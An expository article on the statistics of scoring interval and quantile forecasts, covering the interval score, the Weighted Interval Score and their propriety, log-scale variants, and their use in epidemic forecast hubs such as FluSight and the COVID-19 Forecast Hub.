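Robert Winkler proposed the score in 1972, in an article on the decision theory of interval estimates. Gneiting and Raftery later derived it from a general result on scores for quantiles, in the 2007 journal version of their article on proper scoring rules. The connection is that a central interval is just a pair of quantiles, and each one has its own score. For a forecast q of the quantile at level τ, the quantile score (also called the pinball loss) is

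τ × (y − q) if y is above q

(1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is at or below q.

The interval score is 2/α times the sum of the quantile scores of the interval's two ends. For the 46-minute trip, the lower end scores 0.05 × (46 − 24) = 1.1 and the upper end scores 0.95 × (46 − 43) = 2.85. The sum is 3.95, and multiplying it by 2/α = 20 gives 79, as before.

### Why honesty minimises it

Suppose a forecaster believes that the outcome Y has some continuous distribution. Her expected score is

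(u − l) + (2/α) × E[max(0, l − Y)] + (2/α) × E[max(0, Y − u)].

Imagine raising the upper end u by a tiny amount. The width grows by that amount for certain. In return, the distance of the miss shrinks by the same amount whenever the outcome is above u, and nothing else changes. So the derivative of the expected score with respect to u is

1 − (2/α) × P(Y > u).

The derivative of the expected score with respect to the upper end u is zero when P(Y > u) = α/2. It is negative for lower values of u and positive for higher ones, so raising u improves the score up to that point and worsens it afterwards. The best upper end is therefore the 1 − α/2 quantile.

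The same argument gives a derivative of −1 + (2/α) × P(Y < l) for the lower end, which is zero when P(Y < l) = α/2. Neither derivative involves the other end, so the forecaster can choose each end separately. She does best by reporting the central interval of the distribution she believes in.

Twenty of the commuter's 200 trips took more than 39 minutes. If she had set the upper end at 39, raising it to 40 would have added 200 points of width and removed up to 20 points of penalty for each of those 20 trips, or 400 in total. Only ten trips took more than 43 minutes, so raising the upper end from 43 to 44 would still add 200 points of width but remove at most 200 points of penalty.

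Because the proof applies to each forecast separately, a forecaster who knows that tomorrow will be turbulent gets the best expected score by reporting the quantiles of tomorrow's distribution. The table gives the expected scores for the two examples where the CWC fails.

| Example | Strategy | Coverage | Average width | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm and turbulent days | Honest intervals | 90% | 17.1 | 18.05 |
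| Calm and turbulent days | Full range on calm days, the midpoint on turbulent days | 90% | 9 | 59 |
| Pinson and Tastu | Honest interval | 90% | 0.966 | 0.98 |
| Pinson and Tastu | [0, 1] nine times in ten, otherwise 0.5 | 90% | 0.9 | 1.65 |

In both cases the dishonest forecaster has narrower intervals and loses, because her rare misses are large.

Counts need more care because their quantiles may not be unique. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) gives the example of an outcome that is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. At the 80% level, the 0.1 quantile could be either 0 or 1, and the 0.9 quantile either 2 or 3. All four possible central intervals have an expected score of 3, although their coverage varies.

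| Interval | Coverage | Width | Expected penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2] | 80% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| [0, 2] | 90% | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| [1, 3] | 90% | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| [0, 3] | 100% | 3 | 0 | 3 |

An evaluator can ask for the shortest of the four, but the score doesn't reward forecasters for providing it. Brehmer and Gneiting add that even perfect forecasts of counts may have to exceed the nominal coverage. With enough data, tests like Christoffersen's would then reject these forecasts, but comparisons by interval score remain valid.

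### Is it the only possible score?

Statisticians call a feature of a distribution elicitable if some score has its best expected value only when the forecaster reports that feature truthfully. The mean is elicitable, because squared error is such a score. The proof above shows that central intervals are elicitable too, but the interval score isn't the only consistent score for them. It stays consistent if we apply any increasing function, such as a logarithm, to the endpoints and the outcome before computing the quantile scores, as long as the expected values exist.

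Brehmer and Gneiting prove that the interval score becomes the only choice under two further conditions. One is symmetry, meaning that the score stays the same if we reverse the signs of the outcome and the interval. The other can take either of two forms:

- Translation invariance: adding the same amount to both endpoints and to the outcome leaves the score unchanged.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying all three by a positive number multiplies the score by that number. This version also requires the score to be differentiable, except possibly where the two endpoints coincide.

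"Only choice" here allows for multiplying the score by a positive constant or adding a term that depends only on the outcome. Neither change affects which of two forecasters scores better on the same cases.

Translation invariance requires g to be a straight line. When the outcome y is exactly at the upper end of the interval, only the lower end l contributes to the score, in proportion to g(y) − g(l). Shifting everything by the same amount must leave this difference unchanged, so g must rise by equal amounts over equal distances. The same reasoning applies to the upper end, and symmetry then requires the two ends to have equal weight.

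Whether to accept the conditions depends on the application. Under translation invariance, a miss of ten hospital admissions receives the same penalty in a small state as in a large one. A planner who has to find ten beds may accept that, but someone who cares about percentage errors won't. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, suggests the logarithmic version for quantities that span many orders of magnitude, such as the number of trees in the United States. It gives the same score whether the forecaster works in inches or miles, but it doesn't work for quantities that may be zero or negative.

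Greenberg was designing an app that trains people to make calibrated predictions, and he objected to both versions for three reasons. One terrible prediction can outweigh a long record of good ones. A user who admits ignorance by giving a very wide interval receives a huge penalty. An outcome at the very edge of an interval gets the same score as one in the middle, which he believed forecasters would find unintuitive.

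No proper score can fix Greenberg's last complaint, that an outcome near the middle of the interval earns no bonus. Brehmer and Gneiting note that, under suitable regularity conditions, every strictly consistent score for central intervals is equivalent to a sum of two quantile scores. In any such score, moving the outcome within an interval changes the result by an amount that doesn't depend on the endpoints, so the score can't include such a bonus. Greenberg accepts that a training program may sometimes have to give up propriety to be easier to use. That may be reasonable for a game, but it would be a bad choice for a competition where forecasters have a reason to exploit the rules.

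### Why not reward the shortest interval?

Since wider intervals score worse, the shortest interval with 90% probability might seem a more natural choice than the central one. The two are the same for a symmetric distribution with a single peak, but the central interval can be much longer if the distribution is skewed. If small values are always more likely than larger ones, for example, the shortest 90% interval starts at zero and all its misses fall above it.

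No score can elicit it in general. Brehmer and Gneiting illustrate the difficulty with two distributions, an example from earlier work by Frongillo and Kash. These are the distributions at the 90% level.

| | Probability spread evenly over [0, 1] | Spread evenly over [1, 2] | Spread evenly over [2, 5] | Shortest 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First distribution | 90% | 0% | 10% | [0, 1] |
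| Second distribution | 45% | 45% | 10% | [0, 2] |

Suppose some score always gave the best expected result to the shortest interval that reaches 90% probability. A forecaster who is certain of the first distribution would then expect a better score from [0, 1] than from [0, 2], by some definite margin. If she instead gives the second distribution a one-in-a-million chance of being right, [0, 1] has slightly less than 90% probability, and the shortest interval that reaches 90% is [0, 2]. But her expected scores barely change, because each is a weighted average over the two distributions. If the second distribution's chance is small enough, [0, 1] still has the better expected score, so she does better by reporting an interval that falls short of 90%.

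Brehmer and Gneiting extend the result to much broader families of distributions, including families of single-peaked count distributions. They leave open whether a score exists for some narrower families, such as mixtures of normal distributions. But an evaluator rarely knows in advance that every forecaster's beliefs belong to such a family.

Another way to simplify the task is to fix the width and ask for the interval most likely to contain the outcome, such as the best two-hour window for a delivery. Counting hits is then a proper score, because the forecaster cannot game coverage by changing the width. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that it is essentially the only proper score for this task.

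### Cooke's objection

Cooke (2022), in *Comment on Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, objects that the interval score treats equally good intervals differently. He wrote in response to Bracher and colleagues, who recommend averaging interval scores over several levels. (His comment also uses coin tosses to argue against judging experts by scores for single variables, which is a separate matter.)

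Suppose the outcome is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The intervals [0.05, 0.95] and [0.1, 1] both have a width of 0.9 and contain the outcome 90% of the time. For the first, the outcome falls below the interval with probability 0.05, by 0.025 on average, and the same is true above. Its expected score is

0.9 + 2 × 20 × 0.05 × 0.025 = 0.95.

For the second, the outcome falls below with probability 0.1, by 0.05 on average, and never falls above. Its expected score is

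0.9 + 20 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1.0.

Cooke's arithmetic is right, and the difference follows from the proof of propriety. The evaluator asked for the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles, but the interval [0.1, 1] gives the 0.1 quantile and the maximum. Someone who used its lower end as a one-in-twenty warning level would see outcomes fall below it twice as often as she expected.

Many users may only want 90% coverage and not care which side the misses fall on. A fair score for them would treat the two intervals as equals, but no score can do this while also penalising intervals with the wrong coverage. To see why, suppose the uniform distribution is an equal mix of two others that differ only in how likely the outcome is to fall in the lowest and highest twentieths of the range.

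| | Probability below 0.05 | Probability above 0.95 | Misses for [0.05, 0.95] | Misses for [0.1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First distribution | 3% | 7% | 10% | 8% |
| Second distribution | 7% | 3% | 10% | 12% |
| Equal mix (uniform) | 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% |

Under each of the two distributions, only [0.05, 0.95] has exactly 90% coverage, so it must have the better expected score. An interval's expected score under the mix is the average of its expected scores under the two distributions, so [0.05, 0.95] must also score better under the mix. But both intervals have exactly 90% coverage under the mix, and the critic wants them to tie. Brehmer and Gneiting use a general version of this argument to show that "any interval with 90% coverage" is not elicitable. They also cite a result that rules out "any interval with at least 90% coverage".

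Users who care more about misses on one side can ask for different quantiles, such as the 0.02 and the 0.92, and score each with its own quantile score. They only have to specify the two quantiles in advance.

Cooke also notes that an expert who may choose her own level will be drawn to narrow intervals. For the uniform outcome, the central 80% interval has an expected score of 0.9, and the central 2% interval has one of 0.51. A single point presented as a 40% interval scores 0.833, better than the correct 90% interval. This is a good reason never to compare interval scores across levels, but it isn't a flaw in the score at a fixed level. Cooke acknowledges that requiring every interval to be at the 90% level removes this advantage, because the single point then has an expected score of 5.

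### What over-coverage costs

The interval score penalizes overly wide intervals only for their extra width. Schweizer and colleagues describe the asymmetry at the 90% level as a slope of 1 for width against a slope of 20 for the distance of a miss. The lower slope doesn't necessarily make the penalty for over-coverage small, because width adds to the score of every interval, while the miss penalty applies only to misses. The total penalty therefore depends on how far the intervals are from the right size.

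The next table shows the expected score at the 90% level when a forecaster centres her intervals correctly but makes them too narrow or too wide. The outcome follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

| Actual coverage | Width | Expected penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.07 | 3.11 | 5.18 |
| 85% | 2.88 | 1.34 | 4.22 |
| 90% | 3.29 | 0.84 | **4.13** |
| 95% | 3.92 | 0.38 | 4.30 |
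| 99% | 5.15 | 0.06 | 5.21 |
| 99.9% | 6.58 | 0.01 | 6.59 |

Making intervals moderately too wide or too narrow worsens the score only slightly. Intervals with 99% coverage score about as badly as intervals with 70% coverage, although many users would much prefer 99%. At very high coverage, the penalty for misses almost vanishes, so the score practically measures width alone.

That happened when Deng and Wang (2026), in *Fusion Gains Depend on the Implementation and the Calibration Target*, tested whether a second data source improves prediction intervals on 18 tasks at a nominal level of 90%. Before scoring the intervals, they widened them with a single adjustment so that they would cover every observation in a new group, such as all the hours of a day, with 90% probability. This is a much stricter target than covering 90% of individual observations. Median coverage across the tasks rose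 to between 99.5% and 99.9%, and Deng and Wang note that width mainly determined the scores.

Their results for hourly bicycle rentals in Seoul show the effect.

| | Coverage before widening | Score before | Coverage after widening | Mean width after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sources | 22.7% | 4,324 | over 99.8% | 3,087 | 3,090 |
| One source | 71.6% | 2,099 | over 99.8% | 3,117 | 3,117 |

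Widening improved the score of the model with two sources, whose intervals had been missing most outcomes. It made the other model's score 48.5% worse, even though that model had also been well short of 90% coverage. The ranking of the two models reversed, and the final 27-point difference comes almost entirely from width. The last column alone doesn't show that both sets of intervals were far too wide for individual hours, so it is worth reporting coverage and mean width next to the score.

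Schweizer and colleagues think the interval score is too lenient on under-coverage, and propose a modified version. If a model's coverage falls below the nominal level by more than chance would easily explain, they multiply all its miss penalties by a factor that grows with the shortfall. With 1,000 cases at the 90% level, this applies when coverage is below about 88.4%, and a model with 80% coverage has its penalties multiplied by about 2.3.

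The modification makes the score improper. A calibrated forecaster still has roughly a 5% chance of falling below the threshold by bad luck, and she can reduce that risk by making her intervals slightly wider than she believes they should be. This barely worsens her ordinary expected score, which is flat near its minimum. If misses do more harm than the 90% score assumes, the evaluator can ask for 95% intervals instead. The penalty then rises from 20 to 40 per unit, and forecasters still do best by reporting what they believe.

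## How does the Weighted Interval Score work?

The interval score measures the quality of one interval at one level, but the organisers of a forecast hub want a single number for all 23 quantiles that a team submits, which the Weighted Interval Score (WIS) provides.

### Why the COVID-19 Forecast Hub needed a score for quantiles

Earlier forecasting challenges for influenza and dengue divided the possible outcomes into bins. Teams gave each bin a probability, and the organisers scored the forecasts with the logarithmic score. Bracher and colleagues explain that this was impractical for COVID-19 because counts varied so much between places and weeks that nobody could design sensible bins in the time available.

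Quantiles solved that problem but ruled out the logarithmic score, which depends on the probability forecast for the exact outcome. An analyst could estimate that probability by interpolating between quantiles, but beyond the outermost ones, at 1% and 99%, she would have to guess the shape of the tail. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who covers 50 states would have about one outcome a week outside that range, and such outcomes have a large effect on an average logarithmic score.

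The logarithmic score had already caused difficulties in the CDC's FluSight influenza challenge. It is minus infinity when a forecaster gives the outcome zero probability, so the organisers replaced anything below −10 with −10, which made the score improper. Until the 2018–19 season they also used a "multibin" version, which is improper too because it gave credit for probability in neighbouring bins. For example, if the score counts all probability within one bin of the outcome, a forecaster who thinks 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely and reports that belief gets credit for only two thirds of her probability when the outcome is 1 or 3. She would get full credit for any of the three outcomes by reporting that 2 is certain.

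### The formula

Take a forecast with median m and K central intervals at levels 1 − α₁ to 1 − α_K, and let ISₖ be the interval score of the k-th interval for the outcome y. With the weights that Bracher and colleagues recommend,

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + (α₁/2) × IS₁ + … + (α_K/2) × IS_K] / (K + ½).

Multiplying by αₖ/2 cancels the interval score's penalty factor of 2/αₖ, so a miss of ten units adds a penalty of ten to the sum at any level. The width is also multiplied by αₖ/2, so a unit of width in a 50% interval counts five times as much as a unit in a 90% interval.

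Dividing by K + ½ puts the score on the same scale as an ordinary error. If all of a forecaster's quantiles equal m, the widths are zero and the penalties add up to (K + ½) × |y − m|, so the WIS equals the absolute error. An early preprint of the same paper gave the median full weight and divided by K + 1, so scores from the first months of the pandemic may not match later ones exactly.

Any other set of non-negative weights would also give a proper score, because honest forecasts get the best expected score on each interval and therefore on the weighted sum. The 2014 Global Energy Forecasting Competition had already used half the WIS, calculated from 99 percentiles.

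### One case worked both ways

A forecaster predicts next week's hospital admissions with a median of 100, a 50% interval of [90, 112] and a 90% interval of [70, 140]. The outcome is 150, which is 50 above the median, 38 above the 50% interval and 10 above the 90% interval.

| | Weight | Width part | Underprediction part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.5 | none | 0.5 × 50 = 25 |
| 50% interval | 0.25 | 0.25 × 22 = 5.5 | 0.25 × 4 × 38 = 38 |
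| 90% interval | 0.05 | 0.05 × 70 = 3.5 | 0.05 × 20 × 10 = 10 |
| Sum | | 9 | 73 |
| Sum divided by 2.5 | | **3.6** | **29.2** |

The WIS is 3.6 + 29.2 = 32.8 admissions.

Treating the forecast as five quantiles gives the same number. All five are below the outcome, 150, so the quantile score of each is its level times its distance from the outcome.

| Level | Quantile | Quantile score |
|---|---|---|
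| 0.05 | 70 | 0.05 × 80 = 4 |
| 0.25 | 90 | 0.25 × 60 = 15 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 0.50 × 50 = 25 |
| 0.75 | 112 | 0.75 × 38 = 28.5 |
| 0.95 | 140 | 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 |

The average is 82/5 = 16.4, and doubling it gives 32.8. In general, the WIS is twice the average quantile score over all 2K + 1 quantiles, because an interval score is 2/α times the sum of the quantile scores of its two ends.

If she had given only the number 100, her score would have been 50, so stating her uncertainty helped her here. If the outcome had been exactly 100, her WIS would have been 3.6, slightly worse than the zero she would have scored by giving only that number.

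### The link to the CRPS

With more and more evenly spaced quantiles, the WIS approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a standard proper score for complete distributions. The CRPS compares the forecast's cumulative distribution function F(x), the probability of an outcome of x or less, with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual outcome:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − step(x))² dx.

For values of x below the outcome y, the step is 0 and the CRPS integrand is F(x)², which equals the integral of 2τ from τ = 0 to τ = F(x). If we swap the order of integration, each level τ contributes 2τ times the length of the stretch below y on which F(x) is at least τ. That stretch runs from the τ quantile, q, up to y, so the contribution is 2τ × (y − q), which is twice the quantile score. The same argument works above y, so the CRPS is twice the quantile score averaged over every level between 0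 and 1. The WIS averages over a limited number of levels instead.

For example, suppose a forecaster considers every value between 0 and 100 equally likely and the outcome is 100.

| Number of evenly spaced quantiles | WIS |
|---|---|
| 1 (the median) | 50.0 |
| 3 | 41.7 |
| 5 | 38.9 |
| 19 | 35.0 |
| 99 | 33.7 |
| All levels (CRPS) | 33.3 |

The Hub's 23 quantiles are evenly spaced except for four extra ones in the tails (1%, 2.5%, 97.5% and 99%). In this example they give a WIS of 29.5, which is lower than the CRPS because the extra tail quantiles have small scores that reduce the average. With only a median, a 50% interval and a 90% interval, the WIS would be 28.8. These differences rarely matter when every team reports the same quantile levels. Bracher and colleagues compared 26 models from the 2016–17 FluSight challenge and found almost perfect agreement between the models' average WIS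 and average CRPS. But WIS values from hubs that collect different quantiles are not comparable, even for the same outcome.

### Width, underprediction and overprediction

The table for the hospital forecast split the score into a width part and an underprediction part. In general there are three parts:

- **Width** (often called dispersion) is the weighted sum of the interval widths. It doesn't depend on the outcome.
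- **Underprediction** collects the penalties for outcomes above the intervals, plus half the median's error if the outcome was above the median.
- **Overprediction** does the same for outcomes below.

For a single outcome, at least one of the two penalties is zero. Averaged over many forecasts, both are usually positive, and a large imbalance between them suggests that the forecasts are biased in one direction.

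The penalties measure how far outcomes fell outside the forecast intervals, while coverage measures how often they fell inside, and a forecast can do well on one and poorly on the other. Bracher and colleagues describe the width part of the score as representing sharpness and the penalties as representing calibration, but the second description overstates what the penalties measure.

A forecast can be penalized even when the observed value falls inside every interval. If the hospital had admitted 105 people, which is inside both intervals but 5 above the median, the underprediction part would still be 0.5 × 5/2.5 = 1.

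Second, even a perfect forecaster incurs penalties, because outcomes should fall outside her 10% intervals nine times in ten. If outcomes follow a normal distribution that she knows exactly, and she reports many levels, penalties make up about 59% of her expected score. So a forecaster whose penalties are larger than the width component on a bar chart isn't necessarily overconfident.

Third, the model with the worse coverage can have the smaller penalties. Bracher and colleagues compared two models, KCDE and SARIMA, that forecast the percentage of doctor visits for flu-like illness one week ahead in the 2016–17 flu season. The two models' intervals were similar in width. SARIMA's 80% intervals contained 88% of outcomes and KCDE's contained all of them, so SARIMA's coverage was closer to the nominal 80%. But KCDE had the smaller penalties and the better average WIS, 0.25 percentage points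 against 0.35. Its forecasts were closer to the outcomes, and narrower intervals could have improved its score further.

### Where it disagrees with the logarithmic score

Bracher and colleagues use two invented forecasts of a count to show how the WIS differs from the logarithmic score. Both forecasts are negative binomial distributions, which are often used for counts that vary more than chance alone would produce. The outcome is 190, far above what either forecast predicted.

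| | Forecast F | Forecast G |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 60 | 80 |
| Standard deviation | 31 | 26.8 |
| 95% quantile | 118 | 128 |
| Logarithmic score (higher is better) | **−9.37** | −9.69 |
| WIS (lower is better) | 103.9 | **87.8** |

The logarithmic score favours F. F's distribution is more spread out, so it gave the outcome a probability of about 85 in a million, compared with 62 in a million for G. The WIS is sensitive to distance, so it favours G, whose quantiles were mostly closer to 190.

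If the count is the number of hospital beds needed, there is a case for preferring G, though its advantage is modest. A manager who prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 128 beds instead of 118, leaving her 62 short instead of 72. Neither score is mistaken, because propriety only guarantees that the true distribution has the best expected score. It doesn't determine how to rank two forecasts that are both wrong.

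The WIS penalises a miss only in proportion to its distance, so a forecaster who calls an event practically impossible and then sees it happen scores only a little worse than one who called it unlikely. In the flu data, two of the 26 models from 2016–17 had fairly good WIS values but exceptionally poor logarithmic scores, because they were about right in the centre and much too thin in the tails. Bracher and colleagues accept that the logarithmic score may be the better choice if a single misguided forecast would have severe consequences. For COVID-19 they preferred the WIS because outcomes far outside the forecasts were common, and a few of them would have dominated the logarithmic scores. In the flu data, the same three models came out best under every score they tried.

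### Large counts dominate the average

Hubs compare forecasters by averaging the WIS over places, weeks and horizons. The average of a proper score is still proper, but the WIS is in the units of the outcome, so places with large counts have large scores.

*Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a CDC study of flu hospital admissions, shows the size of the effect. In the 2024–25 season, an ensemble that took the median of the teams' forecasts had an average WIS of 2,828 for the whole United States and 75 for states and territories. In an average of the national forecast and 52 states and territories, the national forecast would account for about 42% of the total. Long horizons can dominate in the same way because errors grow further ahead, so Bracher and colleagues recommend also looking at each horizon separately.

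They don't regard the dominance of large counts as a flaw. Predicting 200 deaths when 400 people die is a worse failure than predicting 2 when 4 die, but a percentage error treats the two alike. They add that the mean absolute percentage error rewards forecasters for reporting a number that is hard to interpret, rather than their median or mean.

However, epidemics grow by multiplication, so absolute errors penalize equal mistakes about growth differently. Suppose a town's cases double from 100 to 200. A forecaster who expected no growth is wrong by 100 cases, while one who expected two doublings is wrong by 200, although both were wrong by one doubling. The average also gives little weight to the start of a wave, when counts are low and a warning would be most useful.

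### Scoring on a transformed scale

One remedy is to take the logarithm of the outcome and of every quantile before computing the WIS. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) give three reasons for doing so.

The WIS on the log scale is close to a relative error. The hospital forecast above has a log-scale WIS of 0.26, roughly equivalent to being wrong by a factor of 1.3. If every number in the example were ten times as large, the ordinary WIS would rise from 32.8 to 328, but the log-scale WIS would still be 0.26.

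Second, scoring on the log scale measures errors in the growth rate. If cases grow at an average rate r over t weeks and a forecaster predicted the rate s, her error is t × |s − r|. Both forecasters in the town with 100 cases have an error of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.

Thirdly, transforming the data before scoring can give easy and hard places similar weight. If the true distribution is normal, a forecaster who knows it has an expected CRPS of about 0.56 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is always 30% of the mean, her expected score is 17 where the mean is 100 and 1,700 where it is 10,000. On the log scale, it is about 0.17 in both places. If the variance instead grows in proportion to the mean, as it does for purely random counts, the square root is the better transformation.

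Like the single interval score, the WIS stays proper if forecasts and observations are log-transformed before scoring. Taking the logarithm of the score itself rewards overconfidence, because it improves very small scores so much that a forecaster gains by gambling on near-perfect hits. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, the best strategy under the logged CRPS was to report a spread of 0.9 when the true spread was 1. Dividing a score by the observed number can also make it improper, but dividing by a number known when the forecast was made keeps it proper.

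Bosse and colleagues applied the log scale to seven models' forecasts for 32 European locations from March 2021 to December 2022. On the original scale, the average WIS was 15,840 for cases and 31 for deaths, so deaths would have had almost no effect on an average over both. On the log scale, the averages were 0.27 and 0.23. The logarithm was also closer to the right correction than the square root. When a model predicted twice as many cases or deaths, its WIS on the original scale was typically 78% to 85% higher, and the logarithm would be exactly right if it were 100% higher.

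The models' ranking on a single forecast rarely changed, but their ranking by average score changed noticeably. Models that missed the start of a wave did worse than before, and models that overshot a peak did better. The Hub's ensemble came first on both scales.

The main drawback of the log scale is that zero has no logarithm. The usual fix is to add a constant to every number first, and Bosse and colleagues added 1. The constant makes little difference for counts more than five times its size, but it can matter a great deal for smaller ones. With a constant of 0.001, the places with the fewest cases received the most weight, while a very large constant gave weights like those on the original scale. An interval that includes zero also becomes extremely wide. With a constant of 1, the interval from 0 to 20 is about 17 times as wide on the log scale as the interval from 100 to 120. This worsened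 the scores of the Hub's simple baseline model, which often gave substantial probability to zero. An analyst therefore has to choose the constant carefully and should check how much weight each place receives.

Someone who only wants to correct for population size can divide the WIS by population instead. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* (Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) does this at the UK Health Security Agency. Per-capita WIS makes large and small areas comparable but still counts errors more heavily at the peak of a wave, which suits hospital managers with a fixed number of beds.

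### The Weighted Contextual Interval Score

Marshall, Parker and Gardner (2024), in *When are predictions useful?*, argue that neither absolute nor relative error shows whether a forecast was good enough to act on. To use their Weighted Contextual Interval Score (WCIS), the analyst must choose a threshold δ, the size of error beyond which a forecast is useless. For a hospital, δ might be the number of beds it could add or remove before the forecast date.

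Each part of the score is then a fraction of δ, with a maximum of 1:

median part = min(|y − m| / δ, 1)

interval part = min((α/2) × IS / δ, 1).

The WCIS is the plain average of the K + 1 parts, so it runs from 0 (perfect) to 1 (useless). In the hospital example, the uncapped quantities are 50 for the median, 43.5 for the 50% interval and 13.5 for the 90% interval. If the hospital can adjust by 100 beds, the WCIS is (0.5 + 0.435 + 0.135)/3 = 0.36. If it can adjust by only 40, the first two parts reach their maximum of 1 and the WCIS is 0.78.

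Marshall and colleagues applied the score to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's four-week-ahead forecasts of hospital admissions in US states from May 2021 to May 2022. They based δ on how much each state had changed its bed capacity in the past. The forecasts were much less useful during surges and declines than in quiet periods, and usefulness varied more over time than between states. Ordinary WIS values would have obscured this pattern, because they would mostly have tracked the number of patients.

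But the results depend heavily on δ. In a second test, on 42 hospitals in Maryland, the threshold grew with the number of days ahead, on the grounds that a hospital with more time can correct a larger mistake. Forecasts 14 days ahead then generally scored better than forecasts 2 days ahead, even though their intervals were wider. A growing threshold may be right for a manager who can move beds at a steady rate, but the better scores don't mean the 14-day forecasts were more accurate.

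The cap also makes the score improper, as Marshall and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose δ is 40 and a forecaster thinks there will be 0 admissions with probability 40%, 50 with probability 20% and 100 with probability 40%. If she reports her true median, 50, the expected median part of her score is 0.8. If she reports 0, it falls to 0.6, because errors of 40 or more all count the same. Marshall and colleagues therefore recommend the WCIS only for looking back at forecasts, not for competitions or for building ensembles.

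### How forecast hubs use it in 2025 and 2026

*EpiFlow* (2026), which forecasts disease from wastewater, calls the WIS the "de facto standard" in epidemic forecasting. Most forecasting hubs now report it relative to a baseline that carries the latest value forward, so a relative WIS below 1 means a model beat the baseline.

Missing forecasts complicate this comparison, because a team that takes part only in quiet weeks will have a low average WIS. Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, apply the standard remedy to European COVID-19 forecasts. For each pair of forecasters, they take the ratio of the two average scores, using only the dates that both covered. Each forecaster's result is the geometric mean of all its ratios, rescaled so that a reference forecast gets 1. Bosse and colleagues note that such ratios are technically improper,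 but that forecasters generally consider them harmless.

CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* adopted the log scale, taking logarithms of the counts before scoring. It left out the national forecasts because their numbers were much larger. Of the 28 models it included, only one had a better relative WIS than the FluSight ensemble, and nine did worse than the baseline. CDC describes its relative WIS as a ratio of geometric means. If it took those means over individual forecasts, it in effect averaged the logarithms of their scores, which slightly favours intervals that are too narrow.

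"Log" can also refer to different calculations. *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics*, a study of West Nile virus, cites the FluSight convention but takes the logarithm of the ratio of the model's WIS to the baseline's. This rescales the ratio but doesn't reduce the influence of large outcomes on the WIS itself. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the logarithmic score for the seasons up to 2019–20 and the log-scale relative WIS for those from 2021–22, so the scores alone can't show whether forecasting improved between the two periods.

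Hubs also report coverage, which is useful because a forecast can have a good WIS even when its intervals are too narrow or too wide. In Europe, *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026) found that the ensemble had a better WIS than the baseline and the individual models in most countries, although its intervals tended to be too narrow. Frutos and colleagues' best national flu ensemble in 2024–25 had a WIS 20% lower than the ordinary ensemble's, but its intervals were too wide, with the 50% intervals containing 76% of outcomes.

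That ensemble gave more weight to models with a good WIS in the previous two weeks. The benefits of such weighting have been unreliable. In each of three flu seasons, at least one weighted ensemble beat the unweighted median, but which one did so changed from season to season. In 2022–23, one of the weighted national ensembles had a WIS 3.6 times that of the unweighted one. Frutos and colleagues conclude that the unweighted median may be the best choice for now. Becker and colleagues likewise found no particular advantage in selecting the models with the best recent scores, but including more models did help. Karami, Redondo Anton and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting*, had more success on three US COVID-19 waves with weights that adapt as models' performance changes, though simple averages remained competitive.

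Kennedy and colleagues added a score for whether a forecast got the trend right, which could be an increase of at least 20% over two weeks, a decrease of at least 20%, or neither. They compared the flu ensemble the agency had used with many alternative combinations of three models. Nationally, it was 47% better than the alternatives on the per-capita WIS, but on average it was 22% worse on the trend score. A hospital manager who needs to know how many beds to prepare might choose a different ensemble from an official who needs to know whether the epidemic is growing.

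## Can an average score be split into calibration and discrimination?

An average score ranks forecasters but doesn't show why one did better than another. The width and penalty parts of the WIS explain some of the difference, but they don't isolate calibration, because even a perfect forecaster incurs penalties. Another way to split the score is to compare the forecasts with a constant interval and with a recalibrated version of the forecasts.

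Suppose a commuter's trip takes 20 to 30 minutes when traffic is light and 30 to 40 when it is heavy, with every time in each range equally likely. Light and heavy days are equally common. One forecaster can tell which kind of day is coming but gives 90% intervals that are two minutes too low, [18.5, 27.5] for light days and [28.5, 37.5] for heavy ones. Another forecaster, who knows only the overall distribution of trip times, gives [21, 39] every day.

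| Forecast | Intervals | Coverage | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | [21, 39] | 90% | 19 |
| The forecaster's | [18.5, 27.5] or [28.5, 37.5] | 75% | 15.25 |
| The forecaster's, recalibrated | [20.5, 29.5] or [30.5, 39.5] | 90% | 9.5 |

These three scores give three terms.

- **Uncertainty** is the score of the constant interval, 19. It depends only on the outcomes.
- **Discrimination** is the gain from replacing the constant interval with the recalibrated ones, 19 − 9.5 = 9.5.
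- **Miscalibration** is what the forecaster would gain by recalibrating, 15.25 − 9.5 = 5.75.

Together they give

mean score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration,

or 15.25 = 19 − 9.5 + 5.75. The identity holds for any forecasts because the recalibrated score cancels out. The hard part is finding the recalibrated forecasts when nobody knows the true distribution.

### From rain forecasts to intervals

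The meteorologist Allan Murphy published the best-known version of this split in 1973, for the squared error of probability forecasts. His method recalibrates a 30% forecast of rain by taking all the days with that forecast and replacing 30% with the share of those days on which it rained. Jochen Bröcker extended the split to every proper scoring rule in 2009, and Sabrina Bentzien and Petra Friederichs applied it to the quantile score in 2014. An interval score is the rescaled sum of two quantile scores, but according to Allen and colleagues, nobody had split it this way before their 2025 paper.

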